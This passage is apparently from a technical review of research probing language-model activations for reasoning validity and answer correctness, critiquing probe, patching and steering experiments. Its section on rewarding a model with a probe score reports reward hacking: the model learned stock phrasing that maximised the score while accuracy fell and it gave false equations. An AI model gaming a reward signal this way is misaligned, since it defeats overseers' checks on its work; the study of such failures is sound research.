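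Circular arguments are also an awkward case. They are valid, because every statement follows from itself, but they prove nothing. The circular solutions also add invented principles that justify nothing, but some of their labels are still debatable. In one example, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution is full of invented jargon, but it also explains that 20 is the number that, added to its double, makes 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks on the grounds that this amounts to the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60. Sun, Yeo and colleagues classify the evaluation as a forced rationalisation because the solution never contains that equation. However, the explanation comes close to stating the equation in words, and readers can use it to check that 20 is right.

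In this dataset, only a missing premise clearly makes a step invalid. If the problem no longer gives the size of the class, for example, nothing in it supports a line that starts from 24 students. As in the paired arithmetic and logic problems, the solution's text stays the same and the change in the problem makes the step invalid. But the changed problem has no determinate answer, so even in these clearest cases of invalidity, the solution's answer is right only for the original problem.

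Under a stricter standard, each step must be justified by what the reader has already seen, and all four kinds are flawed. The instructions for the 0-to-3 scale use this standard and list "logical leaps" among the errors. Their examples include a shuffled solution that earns 1 point and a solution with an invented premise that earns 0. They don't include a solution with a missing step, and people were close to chance on those solutions too.

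The choice of standard also affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These models failed on the flawed solutions much as the reasoning models did. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suggest that automatic training labels are partly responsible, because a strong model can often continue from a jumbled or incomplete solution to the right answer. Labels based on such continuations measure how reliably the model can still reach that answer, so a gap it can fill barely lowers them.

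### A probe trained on correct verdicts

For the experiments on activations, Sun, Yeo and colleagues used open models, GPT-oss-20B from OpenAI and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 235 billion parameters. The models now graded each solution simply as correct or incorrect. Their verdicts divide the solutions into three groups:

| Group | Reasoning | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | sound | correct |
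| B | flawed | correct |
| C | flawed | incorrect |

All three groups have right answers, except possibly where premises are missing. A probe that separates the groups therefore can't be relying on whether the answer is right, which is a strength of the design.

The main probe is a logistic regression trained on groups A and C to predict whether the reasoning is sound. In GPT-oss-20B, its accuracy on held-out solutions from these groups peaked at about 89% at layer 18. Its accuracy on group B was below 50%, so it classified as sound most of the flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. In the Qwen models, accuracy was also high on A and C in the middle and late layers, but at or below chance on B. Sun, Yeo and colleagues conclude that a valid final answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

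This conclusion doesn't follow, because the verdict and the truth coincide in groups A and C. A probe that read only the model's verdict would do well on both and would classify all of group B as sound. To see what the result can establish, let *v* be +1 for sound reasoning and −1 for flawed reasoning, and let *m* be +1 if the model accepts the solution and −1 if it rejects it. Suppose the probe's score combines the two:

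$$s = \alpha v + \beta m$$

The score is α + β for group A, −α − β for group C and β − α for group B. With a cutoff of 0, the probe classifies group B as sound whenever β is greater than α. Accuracy below 50% on group B therefore suggests that information tied to the verdict outweighs information about the flaw in most of those cases. α could be 0, meaning the probe detects nothing about the flaw, or it could still be sizeable.

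The comparison also cannot show that the right answer leads the model to accept flawed solutions, because all the solutions in the three groups have right answers. A fourth group of sound solutions that the model rejected would help too. Lu's study of self-judgement, described earlier, used both kinds of disagreement between the verdict and the truth, but only one kind is available here.

There is another possible reason for the failure on group B, which is that it contains different flaws. The appendix gives GPT-oss-20B's detection rate for each flaw. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, the groups have roughly this composition:

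| Flaw | Rejected (group C) | Accepted (group B) |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 240 | 16 |
| Missing premise | 176 | 82 |
| Shuffled steps | 59 | 200 |
| Missing step | 94 | 134 |

Nearly three quarters of the solutions in group C are circular or missing a premise, while more than three quarters of those in group B have shuffled or missing steps. So the probe was trained mostly on one pair of flaws and tested mostly on the other. It could tell many of the circular solutions from the sound ones by their academic prose, but that would not help it recognise a solution with its steps out of order.

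Sun, Yeo and colleagues also trained probes on random labels, and the accuracy of these probes fell to chance, as expected. This control doesn't rule out that the probes trained on the real labels rely on verdicts or on features of particular flaws.

### What a probe trained on all groups adds

A probe trained on all three groups is more informative because groups A and B have the same verdict, so the probe can separate them only by using something other than the verdict. Sun, Yeo and colleagues report that this probe's accuracy on group B stays near chance in GPT-oss-20B, and conclude that these flawed solutions are "linearly inseparable" from sound ones. The pattern varies in the Qwen models, although accuracy is generally lower on group B than on group C.

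However, a probe with 50% accuracy on group B may still distinguish flawed solutions from sound ones better than chance. Every solution in group B is flawed, so accuracy is the share that the probe labels flawed. If the probe labeled 50% of group B flawed but only 10% of group A, it would flag flawed solutions five times as often as sound ones, although the model accepted both. The AUROC for group A against group B would avoid this problem.

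The appendix also reports how the all-groups probe did on each flaw, using solutions held out from its training. These are the shares of flawed solutions that the verdict and the probe identified:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, verdict | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-4B, verdict | Qwen3-4B, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdict | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
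| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 17.2% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 13.7% | 65.5% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

The figures for shuffled steps are hard to reconcile with inseparability. GPT-oss-20B accepted 77.2% of the shuffled solutions, which places them in group B, and rejected the other 22.8%. The probe identified 84.0% of all shuffled solutions. Even if that included every one the model rejected, the remaining 61.2 percentage points must come from group B, so the probe identified at least 79% of the shuffled solutions in that group. The same calculation gives minimums of 81% for Qwen3-4B and 85% for Qwen3-235B.

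In GPT-oss-20B, the average for the whole of group B could still be near 50%. Applying the calculation to all four flaws gives a minimum of about 47%, provided the two columns describe comparable samples. An average near 50% would hide a large difference between shuffled solutions, which the probe usually identifies, and others that it usually misses. For the two Qwen models, the minimums are about 60% and 58%.

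The table covers only flawed solutions, so it doesn't show how often the probe flags sound ones. A probe that labelled most solutions flawed, including sound ones, would also score well. But in GPT-oss-20B the probe flagged only 57% of solutions with a missing step, and it probably flags sound solutions no more often than that. The 84% for shuffled steps is therefore unlikely to come only from flagging solutions indiscriminately.

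So there is some evidence that the activations distinguish flawed solutions from sound ones when the model accepts both. The study's main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of this probe. The main text says that group B can't be linearly separated from valid reasoning. The appendix says that the model's representations keep enough signal to detect shuffled and missing steps, and that the errors arise mainly when the model turns those representations into a verdict.

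The appendix has stronger evidence for shuffled steps, but a probe can detect that steps are out of order without the model representing the reasoning as invalid. A shuffled solution refers to numbers before calculating them and may begin with its last line, so a classifier that read only the text might also identify it. Comparing the probe with such a classifier would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the activations.

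A model may also identify that the steps are out of order but not treat this as an error. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote that the order of one shuffled solution was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. This was correct by the logical standard but didn't follow the grading instructions. The simpler instructions for the activation experiments call for rejecting gaps, invalid steps and invented premises, but never mention order. Shuffled solutions make up nearly half of group B in GPT-oss-20B, and the model accepted many of them under these instructions.

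For missing premises, where a step really doesn't follow, the probe does slightly worse than the verdict in GPT-oss-20B and about 5 points better in the two Qwen models. Sun, Yeo and colleagues take this to mean that the models often fail to detect the missing fact at all. Missing premises are the flaw closest to logical invalidity, so these results give little sign of a validity signal that the verdict doesn't reflect.

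### The probe's score during the evaluation

Since the models reason at length before giving a verdict, researchers can track the probe's score during the evaluation. Sun, Yeo and colleagues recorded activations after each tenth of the model's thinking. They trained probes on groups A and C at each point, picked the most accurate layer, and applied the probes to all three groups.

In GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that the solution was sound stayed near 1 for group A and near 0 for group C throughout. For group B, it started at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The Qwen probes also tended to place group B with group A, increasingly so as the evaluation went on. Sun, Yeo and colleagues interpret the rise as the right answer gradually overriding the model's representation of flawed reasoning.

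Selection alone could produce the same curve. Group B contains only solutions that the model ended up accepting, so a probe that reads the model's emerging verdict must end with a high score. The score would start near the middle if the model was undecided about these solutions at first. The steadier scores for the other groups fit this explanation, since group C contains many circular solutions that are easy to reject.

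The model eventually accepts the solutions in both groups, but early in the evaluation the probe gives group B a much lower score than group A. This could mean that α in the formula above is larger early on, so that the activations contain some information about the flaw and later lose it. It could also mean only that the verdict is not yet settled. A probe trained at each point to separate group A from group B would be a better test, because the final verdict is the same for both. If its accuracy fell as the evaluation proceeded, that would be evidence that information about the flaw disappears.

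The curves for groups A and C may also be too smooth. Accuracy on held-out solutions was between 75% and 90%, depending on the model. Average scores so close to 1 and 0 are hard to explain at that accuracy unless the averages include solutions from the training set.

### Patching in a wrong answer

The patching experiment was meant to show that the right answer causes the failures. Sun, Yeo and colleagues copied solutions from group B that ended in a whole number *N*, keeping the steps but changing the answer to *N* + 1. They then ran the model on each original solution, replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with those from the copy, and let the model write its evaluation.

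Replacing the activations in every layer changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 80.5% of cases in Qwen3-0.6B, 52.2% in Qwen3-4B, 55.6% in GPT-oss-20B, and between 40% and 46% in Qwen3-235B, depending on the flaw. The probe's score for patched solutions started higher than before but then fell towards the level of group C.

Replacing the activations at the answer's tokens in every layer is practically the same as typing the wrong answer. The text before the answer is identical in the two runs, and the answer affects later tokens only through the activations at its own tokens. When those activations all come from the run with *N* + 1, the rest of the model computes what it would have if the solution had ended in *N* + 1. The experiment therefore shows how the model grades an altered solution, but provides little evidence about where or how the model represents the answer.

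A wrong answer is also a good reason to reject a solution. Changing the final answer from 19 to 20 adds an error if the last step still gives 19. The sum-checking circuits described earlier respond to this kind of mismatch, so the model can reject the solution without detecting the original flaw.

In one published example, a student "simplifies" an algebraic expression with empty jargon, and GPT-oss-20B accepts the result. After the patch changes 21*a*⁵ to 22*a*⁵, the model works out the expression and rejects the solution because the coefficient is wrong. It still doesn't object to the jargon. The classification nevertheless counts this as "strict rejection", a label meant for evaluations that identify the reasoning flaw.

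A similar objection applies to the reported shift away from solving the problem first. Claude Haiku's instructions define this category as solving the problem, matching the result with the student's answer and then glossing over the steps. After the patch, the answers usually no longer match, so fewer evaluations can fit the definition, even if the evaluator still solves the problem first.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues report flip rates only for group B. The missing control is to apply the same patch to sound solutions in group A. If the model rejected sound solutions about as often as flawed ones, the experiment would show only that wrong answers lead to rejection. If it rejected flawed solutions more often, the wrong answer might also have made the model check the steps more closely.

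Removing the answer line would be an even better test because it takes away the right answer without adding an error. A model with an answer confirmation bias should then find more of the original flaws. Researchers would also need to check its explanations and count only the rejections that identify the flaw.

Flip rates did not differ significantly between the four flaws in any of the three models tested. Sun, Yeo and colleagues take this as evidence that the right answer matters regardless of the flaw. But it also fits the simpler explanation that the models rejected the solutions because the altered number did not match the steps, since that change is the same for every flaw. Solutions with a missing premise flipped in 40% to 60% of cases, although their problems no longer had an answer for the models to confirm. The mismatch could account for those flips. The test is also weak for circular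 solutions, because the models accepted so few of them.

GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B still accepted almost half of the altered solutions, whereas a model that solved each problem and compared the answers should have rejected nearly all of them. In one case, GPT-oss-20B's response described the explanation as unclear but accepted the solution because "the answer is correct", although the patch had changed the answer from 9 to 10. Either the model did not detect the change or it gave more weight to the rest of the text.

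Sun, Yeo and colleagues also patched one layer in each model, the one where the probe was most accurate. This flipped 47.2% of verdicts in Qwen3-0.6B (layer 15), 27.6% in Qwen3-4B (layer 19) and 14.2% in GPT-oss-20B (layer 16). They argue that the representations in these layers affect the verdict and also carry information about validity.

However, patching one layer also changes the higher layers at the answer's tokens, which build on the patched activation and so take on the values for *N* + 1. Later tokens then have access to the original answer below the patched layer and the altered one from that layer upward. The flip rate therefore depends on how much information about the answer reaches later tokens at or above the patched layer. This also explains why patching early layers, which Sun, Yeo and colleagues compare to replacing the text directly, flipped many verdicts.

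The patch also replaces everything the activation contains about the answer, including the number itself, so it doesn't isolate the direction that the probe uses. To test that direction, researchers could change the activations along it while keeping the answer at *N*, and see whether the model starts rejecting the flawed steps. They would need to do the same with sound solutions, to check that the change doesn't just make the model more likely to reject any solution.

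## What predicts a right answer in a model's own reasoning

In the grading experiments, models judged solutions that someone else had written. When a model solves a problem itself, probes on its activations can often predict whether it will get the answer right. They can do so at the end of the trace, at its first step, and even when the model has only read the problem.

These probes are trained on whether answers are correct, so a high AUROC is not direct evidence about whether the steps are valid. It may not reflect the reasoning at all, because a probe can predict many failures by detecting that a problem is hard. In mathematics, difficulty probably explains much of the signal, but some of it comes from the particular attempt.

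### Intermediate answers in long traces

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then tries another approach, so one trace can contain several answers to the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to find any answer in each chunk and compare it with the true one. They merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring chunk, so each final chunk had one answer, labelled right or wrong.

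The probe's input is the last layer's activation at the last token of a chunk. Zhang and colleagues started with a small neural network and searched over its size. They often ended up with no hidden layer, which makes the probe linear.

They tested six open reasoning models on GSM8K, MATH, AIME (a harder mathematics competition) and KnowLogic (a set of logic questions). These are the AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1:

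| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained and tested on AIME scored 0.80, though the AIME figures are imprecise because the test set has only 30 problems. Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in performance, but the mathematics probes did badly on logic. Surprisingly, the logic probe ranked mathematics answers more accurately than logic answers, so it must detect something that the two subjects share.

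Zhang and colleagues also stress that the probes are well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are right, for example. The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of right answers, was at most 0.10 in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It rose to between 0.25 and 0.31 when probes trained on other datasets scored AIME answers. A probe can be well calibrated even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If it gave every answer the same probability, equal to the overall share of right answers, its calibration error would be zero.

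The probe could also predict whether the next answer would be right before the model had written it. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through, and 79% at its peak. About 77% of this model's MATH chunks contain a right answer, though, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the probe at its peak. The AUROC also rose towards the end of a chunk, which is better evidence of a signal. But in every chunk after the first, the model has already written at least one answer to the problem. If the model is only checking that answer, the probe could predict the next one by detecting whether the previous one was right.

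### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop reasoning early. As soon as the probe's estimate that an intermediate answer was correct passed a threshold, they cut the trace and took that answer as final. With a threshold of 0.85, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 88.2% of the MATH problems with about 24% fewer tokens, compared with 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. Stopping every trace after the same number of chunks was up to 5 percentage points less accurate for a similar number of tokens.

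A probe that recognised only difficulty could produce some of this gain. It would stop at the first answer on easy problems, where that answer is usually right, and let the model continue on hard ones, whereas stopping after a fixed number of chunks treats all problems alike. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that MATH was public before the models were trained, so a probe may also partly detect answers that the model remembers.

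Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information. The models do waste tokens, but there is a simpler explanation for the five distilled models, which learned to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. If DeepSeek-R1 keeps checking after a right answer in those traces, the distilled models will too, whether or not their activations encode correctness.

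### A claim about hidden errors

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect their own reasoning errors internally but express confidence in the results. They had nine models solve problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They recorded the activation at the last token of each reasoning trace and trained a linear probe on 100 problems to predict whether the answer was wrong.

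In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 other problems. The model's own confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.87 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones, and had an AUROC of only 0.674. A probe on the activation after the first step had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model has information about its error before any error appears in the text.

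The labels can't support this conclusion, because they describe only the final answer. Suppose a model working on the egg problem writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then gets the subtraction wrong. The first step is valid but is labeled "wrong answer", so a probe that predicts this label from that step is forecasting a later failure rather than detecting an error. Yuan and colleagues don't report where the first error occurs in each trace, so they can't tell forecasts from detections.

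Some of the errors are easy to see in the text. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a farmer collects 260 litres of milk a day, and the model calculates the weekly total as "260 × 30 = 7800". The equation is true, but a week has 7 days. Yuan and colleagues compare the probe with a text classifier only on the first step, so the 0.953 for the whole trace has no text baseline.

The first-step comparison also gives the probe an advantage, because its activation depends on both the problem and the step, whereas the text classifier receives only the step. A classifier given both might well have scored higher. The 95% confidence interval for the probe is 0.634 to 0.840, so the true gap could be much smaller than 0.197. The comparison with stated confidence is similarly uneven, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model rated itself without such training.

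Yuan and colleagues also report two different AUROCs for the probe on the full trace, 0.953 in a table based on 200 problems and 0.800 in one based on 89. They don't explain the difference. They say the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance, which is its AUROC of 0.787 divided by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure gives 83%, or 63% if performance is measured as improvement over guessing.

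Unfinished traces might account for part of the higher score. The settings limit a chain of thought to 512 tokens, or 1,024 in a setting called "full". A trace that reaches the limit stops mid-solution and counts as wrong if it contains no answer, and a probe that reads the last token could easily detect the cutoff. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems while the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 65%, which would be surprising unless many of the larger model's traces were cut off or its answers misread. A probe for Qwen2.5-3B also reached 0.917 after training on just 10 problems, so the signal it uses is easy to find. Repeating the analysis on finished traces alone would show whether unfinished traces raise the score.

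The result is also less general than the scores above 0.9 in five of the nine models make it seem, because those scores come from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. On new problems, Yuan and colleagues report scores for five models. These range from 0.724 to 0.956, and only Qwen2.5-3B scores above 0.9.

### Hard problems and bad attempts

Difficulty alone can produce a very high AUROC. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 90% of attempts succeeding, and half are hard, with 10% succeeding. A probe that recognises only the type of problem gives all attempts at the same problem the same score. Of the right answers, 90% come from easy problems, compared with 10% of the wrong ones. By the formula for two-valued labels given earlier, the AUROC is

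$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{2} = 0.9$$

The probe achieves this without any information about the reasoning, so it would do no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

Yuan and colleagues tested for this by sampling five traces for each of 50 problems and comparing the right and wrong traces on problems that had both. Each model had only 13 to 24 such problems. They measured the gap with *Cohen's d*, the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation, which was 0.55 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.69 in Llama 3.1 8B. They give the range in the text as 0.55 to 0.83, which doesn't match these values.

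For roughly normally distributed scores, a *d* of 0.13 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, and a *d* of 0.69 to about 0.69. The value for Qwen2.5-3B corresponds to about 0.65, far below the headline AUROC of 0.953. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong traces on these problems had an average score of 0.481, so a monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 would not flag a wrong trace with that score. In a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the right traces had higher error scores than the wrong ones (*d* = −0.30), but the difference was not significant. Some evidence of a signal specific to the attempt remains after the control, but the signal is much weaker than the headline figure suggests.

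Choosing the best of several traces is a practical version of the same test, since difficulty can't help to choose between attempts at one problem. Yuan and colleagues generated 12 traces for each problem and took the one with the lowest error score:

| Method of choosing among 12 traces | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random trace | 56% | 72% |
| Probe | 62% | 70% |
| Most common answer | 75% | 75% |
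| Perfect choice | 88% | 91% |

The probe was slightly better than chance in the smaller model and slightly worse in the larger one. Taking the most common answer worked better in both. We would expect this if the probe's output depended more on the problem than on the attempt.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports a stricter test with its analysis fixed in advance. Adding summary features of a model's internal dynamics during a run to a difficulty baseline did not detectably improve AUROC. A later search over windows of 128 to 2,048 tokens found no exception. The study also reconstructed an earlier positive result from the start of traces, but the signal fell to chance in comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

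Early activations may still contain information about an attempt. Summary features discard much of what an activation contains, and the early probe in Kirin's study, described earlier, did better than chance within questions. Both studies indicate that an AUROC calculated across problems is weak evidence about the reasoning.

### Predicting success before the model starts

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated a token. The model had not yet written any reasoning steps, so any success the probes had in predicting a right answer had to come from the problem and the model's ability to solve it.

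For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probes predicted whether the model's single most likely solution would be right with an average AUROC of 0.84 over three mathematics datasets. A baseline that used the question's words scored 0.64, and one that used its length scored 0.61. In the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the probe scored 0.68, lower than the question-length baseline at 0.73.

The models and datasets differ, so these scores can't be compared exactly with the 0.787 that Yuan and colleagues found after the first step. But they show that a probe can reach a score of this size without any written reasoning. The natural baseline for a first-step probe is a probe on the same model just before that step, and only the improvement over it could reflect what the model wrote in the step.

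Difficulty for the model differs from difficulty for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. The rank correlation between the probes' predictions and these ratings was 0.83 to 0.87. Predictions of the model's own success rate were less accurate (0.40 to 0.64), but they were still better than the human ratings at identifying which problems the model would fail.

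Predicting success became harder as the models reasoned for longer. In GPT-oss-20B, moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because success depends more on what happens during a long trace, which can't be predicted from the prompt. A small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may still have been present in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

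A probe that predicts which problems a model will fail is useful even if it doesn't detect whether the model's steps are valid. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained such a probe for each of several models and sent every problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive model at about 70% lower cost.

### Four attempts to use the signal

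Yuan and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B by steering, choosing among traces, asking for a correction, and patching. They judged that all four methods failed and concluded that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments are much less decisive than this phrase suggests.

Choosing among traces tests whether the probe can rank attempts at one problem. It doesn't test causation, because it leaves the activations unchanged, and problem difficulty better explains the weak ranking result. Asking for a correction doesn't test causation either. Accuracy fell by 3 points when Yuan and colleagues asked the model to review every solution, and rose by 1 point when they asked it to review only the wrong ones. Even a perfect error detector would therefore have improved accuracy very little, because these models could rarely repair a solution when told to look for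 mistakes.

The steering experiment changed the activations along the probe's weights, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the ablation formula from earlier, while α = 8 multiplies the component along the direction by −7. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy changed by at most 3 points up to α = 5 and fell by 6 points at α = 8. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest change was a gain of 4 points, also at α = 8. With 200 problems, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 3.5 points, so most of these changes could be noise.

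The steering direction may also be wrong. The probe was trained on standardised activations, in which each dimension is rescaled to have the same spread. The published steering code, which Yuan and colleagues describe as simplified, appears to apply the probe's weights directly to the original activations. Converting the weights to the original units requires dividing each one by the standard deviation of its dimension.

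Even with that correction, the probe's weights might be a poor choice for steering. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared probe weights with the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The weights pointed in a very different direction and changed more when the probe was trained on different questions. A probe may assign weights mainly to cancel noise, as in the earlier comparison of logistic regression with the difference in means.

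### What patching broke

For patching, Yuan and colleagues used problems with both right and wrong traces. They took activations from a right trace and blended them into a new attempt:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h_{\text{wrong}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{correct}}$$

They also tried subtracting the error direction. These are the accuracies:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
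| Replace with activations from the right trace | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, α = 0.3 | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

Yuan and colleagues take the collapse at α = 0.5 as their strongest evidence that the signal is not causal. But blending activations from two traces can ruin the text for reasons unrelated to correctness. Two traces of the same problem use different words in different places, so an activation for "36" in one may be mixed with an activation for "therefore" in the other. The average may not resemble any activation the model normally produces. If blending destroys the model's ability to write coherent text, the experiment can't show what role one direction plays in its reasoning.

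A useful control would blend in activations from another wrong trace, or from a differently worded right trace when the model is already heading toward a right answer. If accuracy collapsed in this control too, the blending itself would be the cause.

The same table shows the paper's largest gain, which Yuan and colleagues don't discuss: subtracting the error direction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 33% to 47%. This is weak evidence of a causal effect, because all the figures in that column are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would mean that the model went from 5 right answers to 7. But a sample this small can't rule out an effect either.

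A deeper problem is that Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy. A model could represent that its answer is wrong without representing the right answer, so changing this representation might not improve accuracy. The change should instead affect behaviour such as hedging, starting again or giving a lower confidence rating. Steering along the error direction and then asking for a confidence rating would test more directly whether the model uses this representation.

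### Activations that lead to the right answer

In other experiments, changing activations did turn wrong answers into right ones. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a model on the same question twice, once letting it write a chain of thought and once making it answer immediately. They replaced the activation at the end of the immediate-answer prompt with one from a token in the chain, then let the model answer. They called the chain's activation *recovering* if the answer was right and *failed* if it was wrong.

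Across 25 tasks, an average of 17% of the activations were recovering in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes separated the two kinds with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas then combined the averages of the two kinds into a direction:

$$d \propto c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

Here *c*⁺ is the average recovering activation and *c*⁻ the average failed one. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along *d*. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. With a full chain of thought, the models reached 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens.

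These directions depend on the answer key, because the method uses the true answers to sort activations into recovering and failed ones. It tries about 200 activations per question, and most tasks offer only a few possible answers, so some activations would lead to the right answer by chance. In a true-or-false task, the recovering activations may be those that make the model output "true" when that is the answer.

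The results for the failed average support this explanation. When Llama evaluated true-or-false expressions, rotating towards the recovering average gave 96% accuracy and rotating towards the failed average gave 7%. Merely removing useful information should leave accuracy around 50%, the level expected from guessing. The 7% looks more like steering towards the wrong answer, although replies without a readable answer also count as wrong.

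The explanation is less complete for arithmetic, where the answers are open-ended. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9% to 86%, and the model wrote short calculations before its answers. The direction may therefore carry information about the solution as well as the answer, or it may encode a tendency to work in steps.

The directions seem to change the answer mostly through content specific to the question, not through a shared signal for correctness. If they carried a shared signal, averaging them over the questions of a task should produce a direction that helps with every question. The averaged directions left mean accuracy at 46% in Llama and lowered it slightly, to 50%, in Qwen. They improved accuracy by more than 10 points only on GSM8K and a second arithmetic task, where making the model write out steps would help.

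In the same study, rotating one activation towards the recovering average raised accuracy to 80% in Llama and 82% in Qwen, but applying the same rotation at every generated token reduced it to 6% in both. Repeating a helpful intervention can therefore ruin the text. The blending experiment needs careful interpretation for this reason, since a collapse after heavy intervention doesn't show that the inserted activations lack useful information.

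### Rewarding a model for a high probe score

A probe that predicts right answers could be useful as a training signal, especially for tasks without an automatic check. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report for a Stanford course, tested what happens when a model learns to maximise the probe's score. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to combine three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, using each number exactly once. A program can check every equation.

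They first trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding equations that passed the check. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer, then predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Problem difficulty probably doesn't explain most of this score, because probes at random points in the reasoning on the same problems reached only 0.562. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts at each problem also raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, which requires information about the individual attempt.

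In 490 traces, the model gave a right answer first and a wrong one last. Another probe, which read the activation at the start of each answer, gave the first an average score of 0.856 and the last 0.154. The signal followed the current answer, with no sign that the model still represented the earlier one as correct. This is good evidence that activations can represent answer correctness separately from difficulty, at least in a small model trained on one narrow task.

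Yeung and Ramaswamy then dropped the check and used the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from the model as it was before the first round of reinforcement learning, the score again reached 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

The model had learned to write in a way that the probe scored highly. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock phrases and patterns such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered lists. Before the probe became the reward, 15% of traces contained at least three of these, and those traces tended to have right answers. After the second run, every trace contained at least three, and the correlation with correctness had almost vanished. In one trace, the model gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as an equation for 25, although it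 equals 84.

The probe had apparently learned style along with correctness, which did little harm until training broke the correlation between them. This is the correlated-label problem from the 1,000-step example, except that training now rewarded the model for producing the cases in which the probe fails. A high AUROC on ordinary traces can't rule this out, because such cases may be rare before that training.

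Yeung and Ramaswamy prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of the check, so that a wrong equation could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the check alone. This method can be used only where a program can already verify the answer.

They also tested whether steering the model along the probe's direction affected its answers. Before the probe was used as the reward, this had no clearly different effect from steering along a random direction. Afterwards, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one, and Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the direction partly causal. But accuracy was 23.7% without steering, 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with the random one, so most of the difference comes from the random direction lowering accuracy. With about 97 test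 cases, the 1.6-point gain from the probe's direction could easily be due to chance.

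## Finding the step at which a chain goes wrong

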